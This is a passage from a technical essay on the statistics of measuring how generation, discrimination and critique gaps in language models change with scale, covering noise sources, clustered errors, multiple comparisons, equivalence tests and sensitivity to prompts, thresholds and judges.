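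The formula also works for gaps, with a question's gap in place of its score and K as the number of answer pairs. However, pairing helps much less. In the example with a pass rate of 0.5 everywhere, every question has the same expected gap, so all the noise comes from the answers, and using the same questions doesn't reduce the number of questions needed. Ten pairs of answers per question would reduce that number from 4,300 to 430.

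Real questions differ, so the table below assumes that pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the judge is always right on half of the questions and guesses on the rest. It also assumes that the expected gaps of the two models correlate at 0.5 across questions. Each entry is the number of questions per model needed to detect a change of 2 points.

| Pairs of answers per question | Different questions for each model | Same questions for both models |
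|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 2,800 |
| 10 | 640 | 450 |
| 100 | 410 | 220 |

With one pair per question, pairing saves only 6%, because differences between questions account for only 13% of the variance. Pairing becomes valuable once averaging has removed most of the answer noise. Using ten pairs per question takes 450 questions and 4,500 pairs per model, while using one takes 2,800 of each. Collecting more answers per question makes sense when questions are scarce and a program grades the answers. When people must rate every answer, as with summaries, adding new questions is a better use of their time.

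In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured these two kinds of noise for ordinary scores, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. He calls them data noise (from the choice of questions) and prediction noise (from the answers). When the comparison is paired, prediction noise is usually larger. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test. Either pairing or averaging over answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

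The balance between prediction noise and data noise depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, but the total noise was about the same. Wang's data cover only tests of correctness, so they aren't direct evidence about gaps, though the calculation above suggests that answer noise matters even more for gaps.

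Wang also warns against the common shortcut of running the whole test several times and reporting the spread of the results. The questions are the same in every run, so this spread leaves out data noise. It is also a poor estimate of prediction noise. In his simulation with 100 questions and five runs, an estimate of prediction noise based on the individual questions had a variance about 500 times smaller than one based on the spread.

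### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far treat questions as independent. But many tests include several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may fail all of them. Miller corrects for this with the clustered standard error, which adds the correlations within each group of questions to the usual variance. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, a version of the multiple-choice reading test in the 2022 study, it was only 10% larger.

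The summaries in the 2022 study also come in groups, with about three questions per passage. If a group has m questions whose gaps correlate at r, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)r). In the varied example above, the answer noise is independent, so with one pair of answers per question, r can be at most 0.13 and the standard error grows by at most 12%. With ten pairs per question, r can reach 0.59 and the standard error can grow by 48%. Clustering therefore matters most in studies that have already averaged away the answer noise. Pairs drawn from the same question also form a group, and counting them as separate observations would make the result look far more precise than it is.

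*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that when a language model grades the answers, disagreement between possible judges adds a term to the error variance that no number of extra questions reduces. If another judge would typically shift the measured trend by 2 points, then with a single judge the standard error can't fall below 2 points. Only the part of a judge's bias that differs between models matters, since a constant bias cancels in the comparison. In two applications, Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small because they ignore the choice of judge and the wording of prompts. In data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between models' answers, the usual 95% intervals missed the true value more often as the sample grew, because they narrowed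 around a biased estimate.

### Five models make a weak trend

Suppose five models are equally spaced on the scale axis and the gap of each has a standard error of 2 points, which takes about 270 questions per model in the first example. The standard error of the slope of a fitted line is 2/√10 points per step, so over four steps

standard error of the fitted change = 4 × 2/√10 ≈ 2.5 points.

Comparing only the smallest and largest models would give a standard error of 2.8 points, against about 2.5 for a line fitted to all five, so the three models in between add little precision. With all five, a fitted change of zero has a 95% interval of about ±5 points, and the true change would have to be about 7 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Estimating the noise from the scatter of the five points would widen the interval to ±8 points, because only three degrees of freedom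 remain after fitting a line.

Adding questions reduces the error for each model, but not the differences between models that are unrelated to size. One model may have seen more proofs in pre-training, and another may have had a better learning rate. If such differences typically move a model's gap by 2 points, the fitted change still has a standard error of 2.5 points even with unlimited questions. Only adding models reduces this error, and it does so slowly. Ten equally spaced models over the same range would bring it to 2.0 points, and twenty to 1.5. If the models are unevenly spaced, the standard error can make the evidence look stronger than it is. With one small model and four large ones of similar size, nearly the whole trend depends on the small model.

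A steady rise across a few models can also easily arise by chance. If the true gap is the same for all of them, the measured gaps will be in rising order one time in six for three models and one time in 120 for five. The rising relative gap in the three Llama-2-Chat models of *Mind the Gap* is therefore very weak evidence by itself. Agreement across families is stronger evidence. In all six families in that study's GSM8K table, the odds ratio was higher for the largest model than for the smallest, which would happen by chance one time in 64 if the families were independent. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that because the families shared the same questions and method.

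### Many comparisons and null tests

Studies of gaps usually test several tasks, gaps and scoring rules, and each one added raises the chance that at least one trend appears by accident. Five tasks with two gaps that can vary freely give ten trends to test. If none of them is real and the tests are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can change the results even on a large test. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) compared nine models on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and applied Holm's method, which demands stronger evidence from each comparison as the number of comparisons grows. After correction for all 36 possible pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant. By a simple calculation from the published accuracies, all three would have passed an uncorrected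 test. Chandrahas had only the overall accuracies, and a test that paired the models' answers might have confirmed more of the differences. For a planned study of ten trends, the strictest simple correction tests each at the 0.5% level, which takes about 70% more questions than an uncorrected test for the same power.

A null test checks the whole procedure by applying it where the true difference is known to be zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) includes one in a study of whether fine-tuning changes tendencies such as seeking extra resources. Each of 40 model versions answered all the questions on seeking extra resources twice. The 95% interval for the difference between the two runs excluded zero in two cases, matching the 5% expected. However, the same unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances,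 an error that repeated runs on one server would not reveal. A null test for gaps would treat two runs of one model as if they were two model sizes. If the "trend" between them is often significant, the error bars are too small.

### When "no trend" is a finding

When a trend is not statistically significant, there may be no trend, or the study may have been too small to detect one. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call confusing these two cases one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature. They recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers try to rule out every change large enough to matter by testing separately whether the change is above a lower limit and whether it is below an upper limit. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting these limits in advance, based on the smallest effect of interest.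 With each test at the 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the limits.

Suppose changes of less than 3 points don't matter. Three studies with the same fitted change of +1 point can lead to quite different conclusions.

| Standard error (points) | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | −3.9 to +5.9 | −3.1 to +5.1 | Not significant, and a change that matters is still possible |
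| 0.7 | −0.4 to +2.4 | −0.2 to +2.2 | Not significant, and any change is too small to matter |
| 0.4 | +0.2 to +1.8 | +0.3 to +1.7 | Significant, but too small to matter |

Kaplan summarizes results that show no change by giving the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. For the study in the first row, this range is ±5.1 points. Readers can then decide whether a change of that size would matter to them.

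Showing that a gap stays roughly the same as models grow takes many questions. For a CD gap of 5 points, a researcher might want to rule out a rise or fall of 2.5 points. A study with five equally spaced models and a pass rate of 0.5 would need between 1,000 and 4,100 questions per model to have an 80% chance of ruling out such a change when the true change is zero. The number depends on how much the mistakes of flaw scores and critiques overlap. This estimate assumes that the models differ only in scale.

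### How flat is the CD gap on summaries?

Saunders and colleagues describe the CD gap on summaries as approximately constant across model scale. Elsewhere they write, more cautiously, that they failed to find a clear trend of critique catching up with discrimination. A non-significant result is enough to support the cautious claim, but showing that the gap is approximately constant requires something like an equivalence test, which they did not report.

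The paper's error bars extend one standard error on each side, whereas a 95% interval extends about two, so the bars miss the true value about a third of the time. When two such bars just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.16, so even bars with a small gap between them can be compatible with no difference. The paper computes some of its bars by resampling whole passages, which allows for clustering.

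Their account of the gap experiment doesn't give the number of questions. The rough calculation here assumes that five equally spaced models each answered all 770 summarization tasks in the test set. It also assumes a flawless share of 25% and ranking accuracies of 0.80 for flaw scores and 0.70 for critiques. The CD gap would then be 3.75 points, and the 95% interval for a fitted change of zero would be between ±1.7 and ±3.4 points, again depending on how much the judges' mistakes overlap. The flat trend would thus be compatible with a change of almost half the gap at the narrowest interval and 90% of it at the widest. With 200 questions, the intervals would be about twice as wide.

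This calculation applies to the share of flawless answers. On the 1-to-7 ratings and the win rates, a pair of flawed summaries can also be informative if one is better, but disagreement between labelers adds noise. If the samples were near the maximum, the flat result is therefore good evidence that the gap did not close rapidly over the range of models tested, but it is weak evidence that the gap stays the same. The slight growth in the GD and GC gaps is no more certain.

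### What the scale axis measures

A trend also depends on the order and spacing of the models. Saunders and colleagues ranked their five models by loss after fine-tuning because the models differed in more than size. Among directly comparable models, this loss correlates strongly with the number of parameters. The ranking is reasonable, but it mixes size with everything else that makes a model good at the labelers' tasks.

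The loss on the plot's axis may also be related to the abilities plotted against it. Training covered summaries, verdicts and critiques together, and the loss is averaged over tokens, the short pieces of text that a model predicts. A critique is a sentence or more and a verdict is only "Yes" or "No", so each critique adds more tokens to the average. A model that is good at writing critiques will therefore tend to have a lower loss and appear "larger", which could make critique seem to improve with scale relative to discrimination. If this happened, the true CD gap would be growing with scale even though the plotted line is flat.

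Imprecise measures of scale make real trends look flatter, whether they rise or fall. If a fifth of the variance in loss is unrelated to the capability that drives the gap, a fitted slope will on average be 80% of its true size. The shape of a trend also depends on the units, because equal steps in loss are not equal steps in computing power. A trend that is straight when plotted against loss may curve when plotted against computing power, though one that only rises with scale will do so on either axis.

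More of the training critiques were on larger models' answers, so small models had to judge less familiar ones. This could make both the GD and GC gaps rise with scale. The effect on the CD gap is probably smaller, because the verdicts came from the same labeling sessions as the critiques and had the same imbalance. But the summary data contained about 31,000 verdicts and only 15,000 critiques. If larger models need fewer examples to learn a task, the shortage of critiques would limit them less, and the CD gap would tend to shrink with scale, an effect that more data could remove.

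On the synthetic tasks, each model size had its own training set, and half of the 100,000 answers to be judged were wrong by design. When a model was almost always right or almost always wrong, keeping this balance sometimes meant repeating questions, so these models may have learned from less varied examples. They are usually the largest and smallest models, which have the most influence on a fitted trend. The training answers were also sampled at temperature 0, while the gap experiment used temperature 1. A more accurate model's answers probably change less between the two settings, so the test may have been closer to the training for larger models.

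Studies with open models can avoid several of these problems by using one family with the same pre-training data and fine-tuning examples at every size. Two or more training runs per size would also help, because if two models of the same size have different gaps, scale can't be the cause. Researchers should treat the typical size of that difference as noise when they judge a trend.

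## Dependence on prompts, thresholds and settings

The gap can differ between two training runs of the same size, and between two prompts given to the same trained model. Researchers measure a model's ability to judge answers with one prompt and its ability to write them with another, so each result depends on the prompt as well as the model. A better judging prompt can therefore widen the measured gap, and a better writing prompt can narrow it, without any change in the model.

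Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of math problems but leaves out the required closing phrase in a tenth of its solutions. An automatic grader marks those solutions wrong, so the model's generation score is 54%. Accuracy rises to 60% when a judging prompt instructs the model to reject solutions without the phrase. The model gains these 6 points without checking any math, and a clearer prompt for generating the answers would have removed the gap.

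Format errors may similarly have added to the gaps in *Mind the Gap*. When the researchers fine-tuned two mid-sized models on their own filtered answers, accuracy rose by more than the gap predicted because the models had learned to keep to the required answer format, so some of the original errors were in format. In most of the judging prompts, the researchers told the model to mark down a solution without the closing phrase, but they did not mention the phrase in the multiple-choice prompt.

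### Three ways to judge the same answers

Song and colleagues had each model judge its own GSM8K answers by several methods.

- **Multiple choice.** This is the method from the trivia test, which scores an answer by the probability the model gives to "Correct". In the version called "top 0.8", the researchers keep the fifth of the answers to each question with the highest scores.
- **Written rationale.** The scored version is CoT-Score, the method behind the scaling trend, with a threshold of 8. In another version, the model ends its justification with a verdict of correct or incorrect instead of a score.
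- **Tournament.** The model compares answers to the same question in pairs and picks the better one in each. The winners meet in the next round, so after five rounds one answer in 32 is left.

The table shows the absolute gap, in percentage points, for the Qwen-1.5 models.

| Model | Multiple choice (top 0.8) | Rationale with verdict | Rationale with score | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | −1.42 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.44 |
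| 1.8B | 2.70 | 1.58 | 0.95 | −0.44 |
| 4B | 4.63 | 2.36 | 2.14 | 2.08 |
| 7B | 7.42 | 4.07 | 1.84 | 3.59 |
| 14B | −5.61 | 1.79 | 1.69 | 3.16 |
| 32B | −1.98 | 3.07 | 1.84 | −1.03 |
| 72B | 4.75 | 3.55 | 2.47 | 6.40 |

The 14B model's gap is −5.6 points when measured with multiple choice, +1.7 with a scored rationale and +3.2 with a tournament. This 8.8-point range for one model is much larger than the 2.5-point range across all seven models when the gap is measured with a scored rationale. Chance is unlikely to explain the 8.8-point range, because even if the gap varied by 30 points from question to question, its standard error over 1,320 questions would be less than 1 point.

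The choice of method also affects whether the gap shrinks or grows with model size. Between the 7B and 72B models, it shrinks by 2.7 points with multiple choice and by 0.5 with a verdict, but grows by 0.6 with a score and by 2.8 in the tournament.

The 14B model improves its answers when it writes a rationale, so its negative multiple-choice result doesn't show that it can't judge them. Song and colleagues conclude that written rationales are more stable than multiple choice. They may well be right, but they based this conclusion on the same results that show the scaling trend. If they prefer rationales partly because the results are steady, the steadiness of the trend is weaker evidence that it is real.

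Multiple choice gave a larger gap than the scored rationale for 18 of the 21 models in the GSM8K table. Combining the two can give a larger gap still. For Qwen-2 1.5B, keeping only answers that passed both filters gave a gap of 7.7 points, compared with 5.3 for multiple choice and 2.8 for the scored rationale. The model was the same in each case, so neither of the smaller figures was a limit on its ability to judge.

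### Thresholds and strictness

Some of the difference between the methods comes from how strictly they filter. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and a judge's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones.

| Threshold | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Accuracy after filtering | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
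| −0.5 | 93% | 69% | 57% | 7 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 69% | 19 |
| 1.5 | 31% | 7% | 82% | 32 |

The judge is equally good in every row. The number of rounds in a tournament has a similar effect. If a judge picks the correct answer in 55% of the pairs that contain one correct and one wrong answer, one round raises accuracy from 50% to 52.5%. Five rounds raise it to 62%, provided the judge stays as accurate in later rounds. But Song and colleagues found that later rounds usually added less, and they suggest that the surviving wrong answers were the ones that benefited from the judge's mistakes.

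A fixed threshold can create a trend in the gap with model size if larger models give higher scores in general. In the example, adding 1 to every score has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.5 to −0.5, so the gap falls from 19 points to 7. Keeping a fixed share of the answers to each question avoids this, because the selection depends only on how their scores rank.

For Qwen-1.5 14B, changing the threshold alone reversed the sign of the multiple-choice gap. The gap was −5.6 points when the researchers kept the top fifth of answers to each question and −2.0 points when they kept the top three-tenths. With fixed probability thresholds, it was −1.1 points at 0.8 and +2.4 points at 0.7.

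Song and colleagues say they reported results at the best-performing thresholds, which were similar for most models. Picking thresholds this way tends to exaggerate gaps, because the best result is partly due to chance. The effect was probably small here, since the thresholds used in the main plots were not quite the best ones in the GSM8K table. Keeping the top 30% instead of the top 20% gave a larger multiple-choice gap in 20 of 21 models, and requiring a rationale score of 9 instead of 8 gave a larger gap in 18.

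They also suggest finding a good threshold on a small model and reusing it on a larger one to save money. This is sensible for filtering answers, but in a study comparing model sizes it could favor the small model, because the researchers chose the threshold for that model.

### Random variation and bias tied to size

A change of wording may help one model and hurt another for reasons unrelated to size. This variation adds noise to a trend, and researchers can reduce the noise by averaging over several prompts. Averaging doesn't help if every prompt is harder for small models to follow. Small models then appear worse at judging than they are, and the gap appears to grow with scale.

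Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and half of all answers are correct. Filtering out the rejected answers then raises accuracy by 19 points, from 50% to 69%. Now suppose a small model judges equally well, but a fifth of its verdicts are unusable because they are misformatted or cut off. If these failures are unrelated to whether the answer is correct, the measured gap depends on how researchers count them.

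- Counting unusable verdicts as rejections leaves the gap at 19 points.
- Counting each as half an acceptance reduces it to 16 points.
- Counting them as acceptances reduces it to 14 points.

A large model with no invalid verdicts would gain 19 points under every rule, so two of the three rules create a false trend. Zhou and colleagues counted each invalid verdict as half an acceptance, which is reasonable for a verdict that carries no information, but researchers should also report how many verdicts were invalid at each model size.

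Valid verdicts can cause a similar bias if they change when the model judges the same answer again. Song and colleagues collected one verdict per answer in their main experiments because of the cost. In a smaller test, they had Qwen-1.5 models judge each answer 64 times. The larger models nearly always repeated their verdict on a given answer, but the pattern differed among the other models.

Suppose that each time a small model judges an answer, it has a 60% chance of accepting it if it is correct and a 40% chance if it is wrong. If half the answers are correct, keeping only those the model accepts on a single verdict raises accuracy from 50% to 60%. Keeping those accepted by a majority of 15 verdicts would raise it to 79%. A model that always repeats its verdict would gain nothing from voting. A single verdict per answer can therefore understate the judging ability of small models, although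 voting helps only if their inconsistent verdicts are right more often than wrong.

### Temperature and instruction training

When Song and colleagues tried sampling temperatures of 0.5 and 1 instead of the default 0.7, the relative-gap trend held except for the 14B model at temperature 1. They attribute this exception to noise and expect that more samples would restore the trend, but the model's multiple-choice results were also unusual, so the model itself may be responsible. They changed the temperature of answers and judgments together, so the test can't separate the effect of more varied answers from that of less consistent judging.

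The instruction-trained models didn't always show the trend. Even Qwen-1.5-Chat's accuracy didn't rise steadily with size, which supports the researchers' decision to rely on base models.

Using base models removes one source of bias but adds another, because judging prompts are instructions and base models have had no special training in following them. Song and colleagues themselves suggest that a model needs some minimum ability to follow instructions before filtering can help.

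The sudoku results are a small test of whether poor instruction-following explains the missing gaps in small models. Instruction training raised Qwen-2 72B's gap from 17 points to 23, although its accuracy before filtering fell slightly, from 8.8% to 8.2%. The 7B model's gap stayed close to zero, at −0.07 before instruction training and 0.13 after. Poor instruction-following is therefore unlikely to be the only reason the smaller model failed, although its accuracy was near the floor in both versions.

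### How sensitive are newer models to wording?

Part of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier studies came from how they scored answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompts each on six benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points, when they scored the probabilities of the answer options. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when another language model compared Gemma-2's written replies with the correct answers.

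Model rankings also became more stable. Among the four open models, the average correlation between rankings under different prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92. A carefully written program that recognized equivalent mathematical expressions gave similarly stable results on the MATH benchmark, so this stability doesn't require a language model.

These findings may help explain the erratic multiple-choice gaps in *Mind the Gap*, because that method also uses the probabilities of a few fixed words. But a stable average score doesn't guarantee a stable gap, because a gap depends on how a judge treats individual answers, and changes in those judgments can cancel out in an average. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, human graders found that Gemma-2 was either right on all 12 prompts or wrong on all 12 for only 52% of 50 questions.

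Nor did Hua and colleagues test how much the wording of a judging prompt matters when the judge has no answer key. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, had 25 models from six providers, including some trained for reasoning, judge 880 items under differently worded instructions. They compared two kinds of agreement:

cost of rewording = agreement across two wordings − agreement when the same wording is repeated.

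If a judge agrees with itself on 97% of items when the prompt stays the same and on 91% when the wording changes, the estimated effect of the wording is 91 − 97 = −6 points. Without subtracting the same-prompt rate, researchers would also blame the wording for changes that happen when the prompt stays the same.

Rewording the prompt reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the loss exceeded the minimum Bellibatlu and colleagues had set for practical importance. Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 was the least stable task, with a loss about three times the next largest. Within one model family, the number of parameters did not predict stability, so researchers can't assume that the choice of prompt is unimportant for larger models.

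The subtraction can mislead when a judge is very inconsistent, because the judge then has little agreement left to lose when the wording changes. One judge seemed less sensitive to wording inside an agent system than through a direct connection, but only because its agreement with itself had dropped more than its agreement across wordings. Agreement also doesn't measure accuracy. A judge could change many verdicts between wordings and still accept the same shares of correct and wrong answers, which would leave its gap unchanged.

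Some results hold up well under other prompts. Zhou and colleagues found in their main study that verifiers accepted more correct answers on easier questions and caught fewer errors made by stronger generators. Both patterns remained when they repeated part of the math study with two prompts that differed substantially from the original. One was a short prompt that asked for step-by-step checking, and the other told the verifier to solve the problem first.

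This is good evidence that the two patterns don't depend on one wording of the prompt. But Qwen2.5-72B judged all the answers, so the experiment didn't test whether verification improves with model size, and a prompt that handicapped smaller verifiers would not have affected the results.

### Where the error comes from

Messing divides the error in an evaluation among its sources, including questions, prompts, models, temperature and repeated runs. For a gap measured with N questions and V prompts, the most relevant part of the calculation is

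variance of the measured gap ≈ σ_question²/N + σ_prompt²/V.

Suppose the standard deviation is 33 points between questions (σ_question) and 2 points between prompts (σ_prompt). With one prompt and 270 questions, the standard error is 2.8 points. Using 100 times as many questions lowers it only to 2.0 points, and adding more questions can't lower it further. With four prompts, the standard error is 2.2 points for the original 270 questions and 1.0 point for 27,000.

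The usual standard errors leave out the variance due to the choice of prompt and judge, so confidence intervals can become less reliable as the data grow. In Messing's simulations with Chatbot Arena data, nominal 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt did reasonably well with 100 comparisons per model, but contained the true value only 78% of the time with 2,000.

The largest source of error depends on the task. On AILuminate, a test of whether models' responses are safe, differences between the three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements between judges about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. On MMLU, which is scored with an answer key instead of judges, about 80% of the variance came from the questions and 2.7% from the prompts.

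On AILuminate, prompt wording alone accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, but the interaction between prompts and judges accounted for 12.4%, because the same change of wording affected different judges differently. This kind of interaction matters most when researchers measure how the gap changes with model scale. A prompt that raises every model's gap by 3 points leaves the differences between models unchanged, but one that raises one model's gap by 3 points and lowers another's by 3 changes the difference between them by 6 points.

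For AI agents, the software that supplies instructions and tools acts like a prompt. Messing reanalyzed results from 17 models in six such systems on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. The effect of a system on the score depended on the model, and this interaction had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The published intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighboring models in the ranking, but once he included this variation, the intervals overlapped for every pair.

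Using several prompts and judges can reduce the error with a moderate increase in the number of evaluations. On AILuminate, Messing projects that using three of each would cut the standard error by 49%, with nine times as many evaluations as using one of each. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5%, with 120 times as many evaluations as the original design. But averaging over judges works only when they supply the ground truth. When D is the score of interest, the judge is the model under study, so replacing it would measure a different model's ability.

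### Choosing settings before seeing the results

Researchers often try several settings and report the one that works best. On the synthetic tasks, Saunders and colleagues first tried sampling settings that gave win rates closer to 50%, and therefore smaller gaps, than the settings they reported. Clearer results are a good reason to choose a setting, but the size of the reported gaps partly depends on that choice.

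Trying more prompts for one ability than for another can create a gap by itself. If equally good prompts give scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten will on average score 3.1 points above the mean. A researcher who reports the best of ten prompts for D and the only prompt tried for C would therefore add about 3 points to the CD gap. Scoring the chosen prompts on new questions removes any advantage due to luck on the original questions. But if some prompts really are better, D still has an advantage because its prompt was chosen from ten.

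Deliberately choosing models and prompts to get a particular answer can distort results much more. Messing cites a re-evaluation of studies that used language models to label text, which found that such choices could reverse the sign of 68% of the significant effects.

A study of gaps can guard against these problems as follows.

1. Before seeing any results, the researchers write several prompts each for G, D and C. Prompts for the same ability ask for the same task, answer format and amount of reasoning.
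2. They use a separate set of questions to set thresholds and fix prompts that produce many unusable replies. Each ability and each model size gets the same number of attempts.
3. They then fix the temperature, the number of verdicts per answer, the rule for unusable replies and the way they will calculate the trend.
4. They measure the gaps on new questions and include the variation between prompts in the standard errors.

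Step 1 requires prompts to share a format so that a faulty prompt doesn't dominate the result. In Messing's MMLU study, one of five prompts left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off. He excluded that prompt. If he had kept it and counted the cut-off replies as wrong, the share of variance due to prompts would have risen from 2.7% to 70%. For the same reason, researchers should report separate trends for multiple choice, written rationales and tournaments instead of treating them as random variations of one prompt.

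Researchers can use several prompts without collecting more judgments by dividing the questions at random among the prompts and using the same division for every model. With 270 questions, four prompts then take the same number of judgments as one. In the earlier example, using four prompts this way lowers the standard error from 2.8 points to 2.2.
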